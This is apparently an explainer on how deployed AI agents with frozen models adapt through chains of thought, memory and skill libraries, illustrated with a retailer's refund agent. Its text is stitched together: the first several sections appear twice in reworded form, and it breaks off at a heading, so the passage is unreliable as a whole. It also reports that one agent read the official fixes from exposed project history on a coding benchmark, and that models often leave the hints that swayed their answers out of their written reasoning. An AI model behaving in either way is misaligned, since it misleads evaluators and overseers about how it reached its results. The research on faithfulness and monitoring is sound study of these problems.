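# Adapting deployed AI agents without changing their weights: reasoning, memory and skill libraries

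## What can change in a deployed agent when its model is frozen

An AI agent is a computer program built around a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce more of it. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent can also look things up in a database, run code or send a payment, read the result, and continue until the job is finished. Companies use agents for recurring work that varies slightly each time, such as fixing bugs in one codebase or answering one shop's customers.

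The model inside a deployed agent usually doesn't improve with practice, because its developer trains it before release and the company that uses it leaves it unchanged. A model whose weights nobody updates after deployment is called frozen. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put it in *Learning on the Job*, an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. An agent with a frozen model can still adapt to its job, but only if something around the model changes.

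Suppose an online retailer that sells electronics uses an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent finds the order, works out whether the retailer's rules allow a refund, pays it or passes the case to an employee, and replies.

### The agent loop

A model stores what it learned in training as weights, a very large set of numbers. Running the model is called inference. A computer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to calculate which token is likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

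A model has no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry the request out. That software, called the harness, runs the tools, manages files and selects the text the model receives. Some engineers reserve "harness" for the part that executes things and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The makers of coding agents tend to use "harness" for everything except the model, and that broad sense is more useful for describing what can change.

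Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle in Codex, a programming agent made by OpenAI. The refund agent would run in the same way:

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a reply to the customer or a request for a tool, such as an order lookup.
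3. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything to the model again.
4. The cycle stops when the model writes a reply that contains no tool request.

The harness can also block tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers attach code that runs before a call and can block it. If it does, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The retailer could use this to stop any refund above £200 that no employee has approved.

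A model's context is all the text it receives for its next step, including instructions, documents, notes, tool results and its own earlier output. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the context each time. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, although OpenAI's interface offers a way to avoid this. According to Bolin, it does so partly because some customers do not want OpenAI to store their data.

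The context can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. The model's own output counts towards this limit. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's four latest models. The usable amount may be smaller, since Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, an effect known as context rot. When a conversation nears the limit, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary.

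A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, its context is lost unless someone or something saved part of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word differently, to mean a stored log of every event in a run. This log sits outside the context window and lets a harness resume an interrupted run. The retailer might keep such logs for years, but a log from March affects a refund in June only if the harness puts some of it into the June session's context.

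### Two routes for experience

Researchers describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy of a language model with two ingredients:

π_θ(a | c)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, c for the context, and a for the next thing the model writes, such as a reply or a tool request. The expression means "the probability of a, given the context c, for a model with weights θ". Two copies of the model with the same θ and c have identical probabilities. They may still write different things because inference usually involves a random draw, but the draw carries no information about the past. So Monday's work can affect what the model does on Tuesday only by changing c or θ.

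During a session, c changes at every turn of the loop. Suppose the refund agent tries to send £120 to a customer's bank card and the payments tool returns the error "only £80 of the order was paid by card". The error is now in the context, so the model becomes much more likely to request a refund of £80. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by text in the context, with no change to the weights. It lasts as long as the text stays in the context.

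Between sessions, c goes back to its starting state. To carry Monday's lesson over, either someone trains the model on it, which changes θ, or the lesson survives as text somewhere and returns to the context on Tuesday. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes its own library of procedures, gives a formula for the second option. With the letters adapted to match those above, it is:

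π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(m | s, M) · π_θ(a | s, m), summed over all items m in M

M is a store of saved items, s is the current situation, and μ (mu) is the retrieval rule, which gives the probability of fetching item m. The context consists of s and m. As an invented example, suppose the store holds one note on refunding an order paid by two methods and another on lost parcels. The model splits the payment correctly 95% of the time with the refund note in its context and 20% of the time with the other. If retrieval finds the right note nine times in ten, the agent splits the payment correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. If retrieval finds it only half the time, the probability falls to 57.5%. The agent as a whole can therefore improve or get worse while the weights θ stay fixed, and a good note helps little if the agent fetches the wrong one. *Memento-Skills* illustrates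 this kind of retrieval error with a comic dialogue in which a customer asks about a refund and the system retrieves a case about password resets.

The formula covers what the model writes. The effects of that output also depend on the harness, which may block a payment, and on the tools. The retailer's order database works as a kind of memory, although nobody built it as one. Once the agent has paid a refund, the order record shows it, and the next session that looks up the order will read that record. The software that serves the model can also change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model name never change, but the company's updates to this software occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

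### Why the weights usually stay fixed

A retailer usually rents access to a model over the internet. The same weights also serve other customers, such as banks and hospitals, so training them on one retailer's refunds would change the model for everyone. Developers can avoid this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one customer, which leaves the shared weights unchanged. Many models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers can add adapters to these models only with the developer's cooperation.

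A provider can stop letting customers train its models. For years OpenAI sold fine-tuning, a service that trains one of its models further on a customer's examples, but it is now winding the service down. In May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Under OpenAI's timeline, existing fine-tuned models can run until the company retires their base models. A retailer that had fine-tuned its refund agent would then lose that training. It could keep a folder of notes for the next model, though that model might not use them as well.

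Some models have open weights, which anyone can download and train, but updating them is still difficult. According to Tablan and colleagues, each weight update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety testing, and it risks damaging old abilities. I think the testing is important for an agent that pays out money.

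## What can change in a deployed agent when its model is frozen

An AI agent is a computer program built around a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce more of it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent can also look things up in a database, run code or send a payment, then read the result and continue until the job is finished. Companies use agents for recurring tasks that vary slightly each time, such as fixing bugs in one body of code or answering one shop's customers.

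The model inside a deployed agent is usually frozen, meaning that its developer trains it before release and the company that uses it does not change it. It therefore does not improve with practice as people do. An agent may work out a tricky request on Monday and have to work it out again on Tuesday. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) try to solve this problem in *Learning on the Job*. The agent can still adapt to its job, but only if something around the model changes.

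A hypothetical online electronics retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent finds the order, checks whether the retailer's rules allow a refund, pays it or passes the case to an employee, and replies.

### The agent loop

A model stores what it learned in training as weights, a very large set of numbers. To use the model, a computer splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses the weights to calculate which tokens are likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called inference.

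According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model has no memory between calls and can request a tool but not run it. The harness is the software that runs the tools, manages files and decides what text the model receives. Some engineers reserve "harness" for the part that executes things and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The makers of coding agents tend to use "harness" for everything except the model. That broader sense is more useful here because it covers everything that can change while the model is frozen.

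Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle in Codex, a programming agent made by OpenAI. The refund agent would run in the same way:

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a reply to the customer or a request for a tool, such as an order lookup.
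3. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything to the model again.
4. The cycle stops when the model writes a reply that contains no tool request.

The harness can also block tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers attach code that runs before a tool call and can block it. If it does, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. The retailer could use this to stop any refund above £200 that no employee has approved.

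A model's context is all the text it receives for its next step: instructions, documents, notes, tool results and its own earlier output. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the context each time. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, although OpenAI's interface offers a way to avoid this. Bolin explains that resending suits customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data.

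The context can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its four latest models. The usable amount may be smaller, because models recall information less accurately as the context fills up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this effect, known as context rot. When a conversation nears the limit, Codex and Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, replace the older parts with a summary.

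A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, any context that wasn't saved is lost. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, "session" instead means a stored log of every event in a run, which sits outside the context window and lets a harness resume an interrupted run. The retailer might keep such logs for years, but a log from March affects a refund in June only if some of it is in the agent's context in June.

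### Two routes for experience

Researchers describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy of a language model with two ingredients:

π_θ(a | c)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, c for the context, and a for the next thing the model writes, such as a reply or a tool request. The expression means the probability of a given c for a model with weights θ. Two copies of the model with the same θ and c have identical probabilities. They may still write different things, since inference usually involves a random draw, but the draw doesn't depend on past work. So Monday's work can affect what the model writes on Tuesday only if it changed c or θ.

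During a session, c changes at every turn of the loop. Suppose the refund agent tries to send £120 to a customer's bank card and the payments tool returns an error, because the customer paid only £80 of the order by card. With the error message in the context, the model becomes much more likely to request a refund of £80. A change in behaviour caused by text in the context, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. It lasts as long as the text stays in the context.

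Between sessions, c goes back to its starting state. To carry Monday's lesson over, either someone trains the model on it, which changes θ, or the lesson survives as text somewhere and returns to the context on Tuesday. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes its own library of procedures, gives a formula for the second option. With the letters adapted to match those above, it is:

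π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(m | s, M) · π_θ(a | s, m), summed over all items m in M

M is a store of saved items, s is the current situation, and μ (mu) is the retrieval rule, which gives the probability of fetching item m. The situation and the fetched item together make up the context. Suppose the store holds two notes, one on refunding an order when the customer used two payment methods and one on lost parcels. When handling such a refund, the model splits it correctly 95% of the time with the refund note in its context and 20% of the time with the lost-parcel note. If retrieval fetches the refund note 90% of the time, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. If retrieval fetches it only half the time, the probability falls to 57.5%.

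These numbers are made up, but in general an agent can get better or worse while θ stays fixed, and a good note helps little if the agent retrieves the wrong one. *Memento-Skills* illustrates this kind of retrieval error with a comic dialogue in which a customer asks about a refund and the system retrieves a case about password resets.

The policy covers what the model writes, but the effects also depend on the tools and on the harness, which may block a payment. The retailer's order database also works as a kind of memory, although nobody built it as one. Once the agent has paid a refund, any later session that looks up the order will find the refund in its record. The model's own behaviour can also change slightly. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model ID never change, but the company updates the software that serves the model, which occasionally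 produces small differences.

### Why the weights usually stay fixed

A retailer usually rents a shared model over the internet. The same weights may be serving a bank and a hospital at the same time, so training them on one retailer's refunds would change the model for every customer. Developers can avoid this with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that serves one customer and leaves the shared model unchanged. But many models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, so adapting one this way requires the developer's cooperation.

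A model's provider can stop letting customers train it. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which trains one of its models further on a customer's examples. In May 2026 the company stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Under OpenAI's timeline, existing fine-tuned models keep running until the company retires their base model. A retailer that had trained its refund agent this way would lose the training at that point. It could still give a folder of notes to the next model, though that model might not use them as well.

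Other models have open weights, which anyone can download and train, but updating them still has drawbacks. Tablan and colleagues list the training infrastructure, the risk of damaging old abilities, and a new round of evaluation and safety testing for every update. The testing matters a good deal for an agent that pays out money. A colleague can read a sentence that an employee changes in a note, but nobody can read a change in the weights that way, so the retailer would have to retest the agent on everything it does.

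It may also have too few examples to train on. In another dialogue in *Memento-Skills*, a doctoral student wants to fine-tune a model on the roughly 200 customer tickets it got wrong. A colleague objects that the model would overfit, learning those tickets but little that would carry over to new ones.

An update that helps with one task can also hurt others, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note. If the retailer trained its model on a month of cases about faulty headphones, nearly all of which called for a full refund, the model might become readier to give full refunds to people who had simply changed their minds. The severe form is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites evidence that rehearsal, or mixing old material in with the new, can protect earlier language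 abilities.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compare the drawbacks of storing experience in context with those of storing it in weights. Saved experiences take up space in a finite context window, and the model has to process them on every call, whereas a lesson in the weights takes up no space in the window. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 50,000 tokens of notes add 20 cents to each call. A refund that took ten calls would cost $2 more, before the discount for repeated text. That is a lot to spend on refunding a £10 phone case, which is a reason to load only the notes the refund requires.

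### Three ways of adapting through context

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into adapting the agent and adapting its tools, and counts memory and skill stores as tools. For a frozen model, it is simpler to divide methods by where the useful text comes from and how long it lasts.

The model produces some of its context as it works. Before it acts, it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which joins the context and so affects everything the model writes afterwards. The refund agent might compare the delivery date with the return deadline, notice that the customer paid in two ways, and plan two refunds before it uses the payments tool. This reasoning is lost when the session ends.

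Memory is text or data stored outside the model between sessions and loaded into its context later. In the simplest form, the agent writes notes to a file and reads them in the next session. The system needs a way to decide what is worth recording and a way to find the right note when a similar case comes up months later.

A skill is a reusable package of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference files. According to Hugging Face, a tool performs one action, while a skill bundles what the agent needs to reach a goal. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it. The retailer's staff can write skills by hand, and an agent can write them from its own experience, as in *Memento-Skills*.

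### One refund request, fact by fact

A customer writes to the retailer with an order number and asks for a refund because the left side of their headphones has stopped working. The agent draws on five sources before it replies.

| What the agent relies on | Where it comes from | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| "Gone dead" means the product is faulty; 12 days is less than 30; how to word a polite reply | Weights | The developer trains the model, or the retailer switches to another |
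| The retailer accepts returns for 30 days after delivery and pays the postage on faulty goods | Prompt | An employee edits the prompt |
| The order came to £120, arrived 12 days ago, and the customer paid £80 by bank card and £40 by gift card | Tool result | The order record changes |
| The payments tool rejects a refund that exceeds what the customer paid by that method, so send one refund per method | Saved note from an earlier session | The agent or an employee rewrites the note |
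| For faulty electronics, get the serial number, check it against the maker's recall list, run the script that creates a return label, then pay | Skill file | Someone issues a new version of the skill |

The agent looks up the order and sees that the customer is within the 30 days. It loads the skill for faulty electronics, asks for the serial number, finds no recall and creates the label. It then searches its notes on payments, sends £80 to the card and £40 to the gift card, and tells the customer when to expect the money.

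Leaving out each source causes a different problem. Without the 30-day rule in the prompt, the model would probably give whatever return period is common in its training text. The answer would sound just as confident and might even be right, so the missing rule would be hard to notice. Without the skill, the agent might pay at once without checking the recall list, and a customer could go on using headphones with a dangerous battery while waiting for a label.

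The missing note would do the least harm to the current customer. The agent would try to send £120 to the card, read the error from the payments tool, and split the amount into £80 and £40 a few steps later. The customer might not notice any delay. But when the next customer had paid with a gift card and a bank card, the agent would have the same weights and the same starting context, so it would again begin by trying to send the full amount to the card.

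## Reasoning about the task at hand, and what is lost when the session ends

An agent with no saved note about payments can still refund the headphones correctly at the first attempt. The order record shows that the customer paid £80 by card and £40 by gift card, and the model learned in training that shops usually return money the way it came. It has to put these facts together before it calls the payments tool, and it can do so by writing a chain of thought such as this:

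1. The order arrived 12 days ago and the limit is 30 days, so the customer is in time.
2. One side has stopped working, so the product is faulty and the retailer pays the return postage.
3. The £120 came in two parts, £80 from a card and £40 from a gift card.
4. Each part should go back where it came from, so the refund needs two payments.

Step 1 combines a rule from the prompt with a date from the order record. Nobody at the retailer wrote the resulting sentence, which is true only of this order. By the end of step 4, the context contains something close to an instruction for this one customer.

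### Why writing the steps out helps

Writing out facts that were already in the context can help a model, partly because of how the network computes. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer.

A model may be asked to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 each time. Starting from 3, the results are 9, 12, 6, 13 and 8. With much larger numbers, researchers know of no fast way to reach the fifth result without computing the fourth. A network that has to answer at once runs out of layers if the sequence is long. If it writes down each result, that result becomes part of the input, and the network can use all its layers again to compute the next one.

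*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute. Without written steps, the network's depth limits how many calculations it can do one after another. With T written steps, that limit rises to T, and a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on repeated squaring and two other tasks that seem to have no parallel shortcut. Networks that answered directly had to be very deep or failed, while networks that wrote out the steps needed only modest depth.

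A chain of thought has to get longer as the problem grows. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds significant power on sequential problems. This fits the test results in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), where models that had to answer directly soon fell towards chance as the logic problems grew, while reasoning models stayed close to perfect.

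A refund takes only four short steps, which a large model could probably manage without writing them down. What the chain does there is bring one fact or another to bear on the decision, and a formula shows how much depends on that:

p(answer | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(answer | x, r), summed over all possible chains r

Here x is everything in the context before the reasoning starts, and r is one chain of reasoning. The model samples a single chain and then answers based on it, and the formula gives the probability that it reaches a given answer. The first factor is itself a product of probabilities, one per step, because the model writes each step conditioned on x and all the earlier steps.

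For the split refund, sorting the chains by whether they mention both payment methods is enough. The numbers are invented.

| Chain | How often, without the saved note | How often, with the note | Correct refund follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions both payment methods | 16% | 97% | 98% of the time |
| Does not mention both | 84% | 3% | 5% of the time |

Without the note, the agent gets the refund right with probability 0.16 × 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.05, or about 20%. With it, the probability is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 95%. The previous section assumed these two figures for a useless note and a useful one. In this example the note changes only the first factor, which is how likely the model is to write each chain. An agent that happens to write step 3 without the note also gets the refund right 98% of the time.

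### From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

In 2022 the usual way to get a model to write such chains was to show it examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems, with their intermediate steps written out, before each new question. On GSM8K, which consists of school-style arithmetic word problems, the method more than doubled the share that the largest GPT and PaLM models solved, compared with prompts that gave only questions and answers. It did not help models with far fewer than about 100 billion weights, which wrote fluent but illogical chains. On single-step problems it made little difference or lowered accuracy.

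Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the chain mattered or only its length. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no chain. Reasoning written after the answer was no better. Both results fit the formula, since dots carry no intermediate results and a chain written after the answer cannot change it.

Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into the weights with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way without any reasoning examples written by people. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules set the reward by checking whether the answer matched the correct one or the code ran, and whether the output had the right format. R1-Zero's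 chains of reasoning were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

A retailer using a reasoning model doesn't have to write eight worked refund examples into the prompt, because the model produces a chain of thought without them. Most providers also let the retailer choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. The model still needs the shop's rules and the shopper's order in its context.

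### Reasoning between actions

The four steps above assume that the agent has already looked up the order. In practice it learns things as it goes, so it has to reason between tool calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added writing a thought to the actions an agent could take. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return a result. It only extends the context from c to c plus the thought, and the agent chooses its next action based on the longer context.

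ReAct tested whether an agent does better when it writes out thoughts between actions, using a frozen model, PaLM 540B, with one or two example runs in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best version with thoughts completed 71% of the games and the best version without them completed 45%. A system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. On a simulated shopping site, the agent bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without them.

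On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the method scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for plain chain of thought without lookups. Yao and colleagues read samples of the failures and found that invented facts caused 56% of them when the model reasoned without lookups and none when it used lookups. With lookups, however, 47% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action.

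Drawing 21 plain chains per question and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4%. This kind of voting estimates which answer has the highest total in the formula, so it helps only when that answer is right. In the refund case without the note, the right answer has a probability of 20%. If most of the remaining 80% goes to sending £120 to the card, a vote would almost certainly choose that wrong answer.

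*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the gains, attributing them instead to the examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance, while the content of the thoughts made little difference. If that is right, the 2022 agents were largely imitating the example runs in their prompts.

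Reasoning models offer a cleaner test because the same model can run with its reasoning switched off. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning settings on agent tasks that each model solved at every setting. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, needed 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning.

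The same formula covers feedback from a failed action. The payments tool's error message is added to x and makes chains that mention the second payment method far more likely. But a tool can correct only the mistakes it checks for. This one rejects a wrong split but would still pay £80 to a customer whose 30 days ran out last month.

### What more effort buys

Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy, but each increase helps less. In *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, accuracy rose with every increase in effort, though the gains shrank at the highest levels. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, across 19 models, accuracy levels off early on easy arithmetic and much later on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

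Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort settings on four benchmarks. When the model Inkling went from low to medium effort on a set of science questions, it solved 21 more but failed five that it had solved before. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at the command line, GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight between its high and extra-high settings, ending at 73 of 89. Each agent task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. They are therefore poor evidence that extra effort does harm, though a customer who pays for only one run could still lose a task by chance.

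As reasoning effort increases, cost rises more reliably than success. On tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, and the number of calls nearly doubled. The agent spent much of the extra effort checking its own work, but it also looked for existing answers. The test environment exposed the project's history, which contained the official fixes, and the model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. With the history removed and network access restricted, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning came from finding existing fixes.

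Extra reasoning helps least when the context lacks a necessary fact. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can extract details from pictures. On this test, moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the highest setting increased the cost nearly a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Similarly, an agent that cannot see the order record cannot reason its way to how the customer paid.

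Sun and colleagues suggest starting every task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and cut the cost by 17.4%. Some of that gain comes from having two attempts. The method also needs a check that can recognise a wrong result, which the retailer has for split payments but not for most of its other decisions.

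### Paying for the same conclusion again

Because the chain is lost when the session ends, the agent has to work out the split again for the next customer with a gift card. For a refund, the extra tokens cost very little. The larger problem is that the agent samples a new chain each time, so with the invented figures above it would miss the second payment method in 84 cases out of 100, no matter how often it had got it right before.

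Reasoning through harder problems also takes many tokens. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, found that Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 20,206 tokens per competitive programming problem, many of them on approaches that failed. Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, give the example of a model that derives the formula for a geometric series in one problem and then derives it again from scratch in the next.

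The simplest remedy is to keep the old chain and put it in the context for a similar problem, as Wei and colleagues and Yao and colleagues did with human-written examples. A whole chain is long and full of details specific to one case, so other researchers shorten it into a template. *Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. According to the summary in *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025), the system keeps a small library of general solution patterns, fetches one for each new problem, fills in the specifics, and updates the library after each problem it solves.

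Didolkar and colleagues extract something smaller, which they call a behaviour: a name and a one-line instruction. The model solves a problem, reviews its own reasoning for steps that would be useful elsewhere, and adds them to a handbook. One entry, "systematic_counting", is an instruction to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap. They built a handbook from 1,000 training problems with an open-weight model based on Llama, then gave that model and another, Qwen3-32B, the entries for the relevant topic as the models solved 500 new problems. Across their mathematics tests, the models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or better accuracy. When the model retried a problem using behaviours from its own failed and successful attempts, it was up to 10% more accurate than when it revised its first attempt, but it wrote more tokens.

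In a larger experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model attempted 93,000 mathematics problems, and a second model condensed each attempt into a short card covering when to use an idea, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and what could go wrong. Cards from failed attempts also included a correction. A keyword search then added one card to the prompt for each of 10,000 new problems.

| Model | Change in accuracy with a card | Tokens written per problem, without and with a card |
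|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.7 pp | 7,490 → 6,106 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro | −0.2 pp | 3,453 → 1,411 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no change | 1,257 → 976 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.8 pp | 819 → 650 |

The cards may not account for all of these savings. The standard prompt for Doubao also included an instruction to stay under a token limit, and the one for GPT-OSS included an instruction to use no more than five words per step. The runs without cards had neither instruction. In a separate test on 1,000 problems with a newer Doubao model, the same keyword search saved no tokens, and accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.5%. The programming results are easier to interpret because the prompt contained only the cards and the problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 15.5% fewer tokens there at nearly the same accuracy. GPT-OSS solved 58.3% of the problems with cards and 54.2% without them, at a slightly higher cost with cards.

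They also compared cards with raw chains on a fixed set of 500 problems. GPT-OSS scored 90.6% with no help, 89.8% with an old chain in its prompt and 91.2% with a card from the full library. With a card from a library of 2,500, it scored only 85.2%. An irrelevant example seems to be worse than none, and a small library often contains nothing relevant.

Building a library also uses tokens. If the source problems took Doubao as many tokens as the test problems, solving 93,000 of them would use about 320 million tokens. At a saving of about 2,000 tokens a problem, it would take roughly 157,000 new problems to make up for this, not counting the tokens used to write the cards. A deployed agent doesn't need this extra solving, because it already produces the chains when it works on its own cases.

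An agent can reuse some of its reasoning before the session ends. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) replaced a model's earlier reasoning with compact records while the model was still working, and its later reasoning usually became shorter too. This could lower the total cost of software tasks, though the quality of the work depended on which models did the task and the rewriting.

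### What the written reasoning leaves out

Turning a chain of thought into a template means assuming that it contains the reasons for the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it does. Anthropic says a chain would ideally be a true account of what the model was thinking as it reached its answer, but that there is no particular reason to expect this.

In the usual test, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how many of those chains of thought mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and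 the training method predicted them better than size did. The rates also depend on how they are measured, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that reads only the final answers will therefore miss most of these acknowledgments, and some vendors do not show customers the raw chain.

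*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 15 models and reports that they acknowledge a preference more often when it comes from the user than from a tool. This matters for an agent that handles refunds, because it learns much of what it knows about an order from tools.

According to one explanation, from the Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the model often does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases the choice at each step, and mentioning it would not help solve the problem. This fits the formula well, since the hint is part of x and changes p(r | x), but r need not mention it. If a customer adds that "your colleague said this would be fine", chains that favour a lenient decision become more likely, but the one the agent writes may cite only the delivery date and the fault.

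Models can leave a simple nudge out of the chain, but an influence that takes several steps to act on is hard to leave out, as the argument about serial computation predicts. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a replication across 11 models, used some hints that gave the answer outright and others that gave it only after a calculation. When a model had to do the calculation to use the hint, it tended to do it in the chain, where a reader could see it.

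A correct answer also does not guarantee a faithful chain of reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, split each chain into steps and mapped which earlier steps each one logically needed. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's dependence on earlier text, when it predicts a step, that falls outside those needed steps. For the final answer, the score rose with the model's uncertainty but was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

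So the retailer could check that a refund was correct and still store the wrong lesson from it. If a colleague's supposed promise had swayed the agent's decision, a template made from its chain of thought would list the delivery date and the fault but not the promise. An employee reviewing the template would then have no reason to look for other refunds swayed by a promise.

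## Writing down experience and finding it again

When the refund agent works out how to split a refund between a card and a gift card, later customers benefit only if several steps succeed. The harness has to record the session, and a person or a program has to judge whether the refund was correct. A model then has to extract a lesson, and the harness has to store it. When a similar request arrives, a retrieval rule has to find the lesson and the agent has to act on it.

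A memory system that stores or retrieves experience badly can be worse than none. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, Xu and Wang (2026) attached four existing memory systems to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model completed 51.5% of the games without memory, but only between 44.3% and 48.8% with three of the four systems.

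### Keeping the log or writing a note

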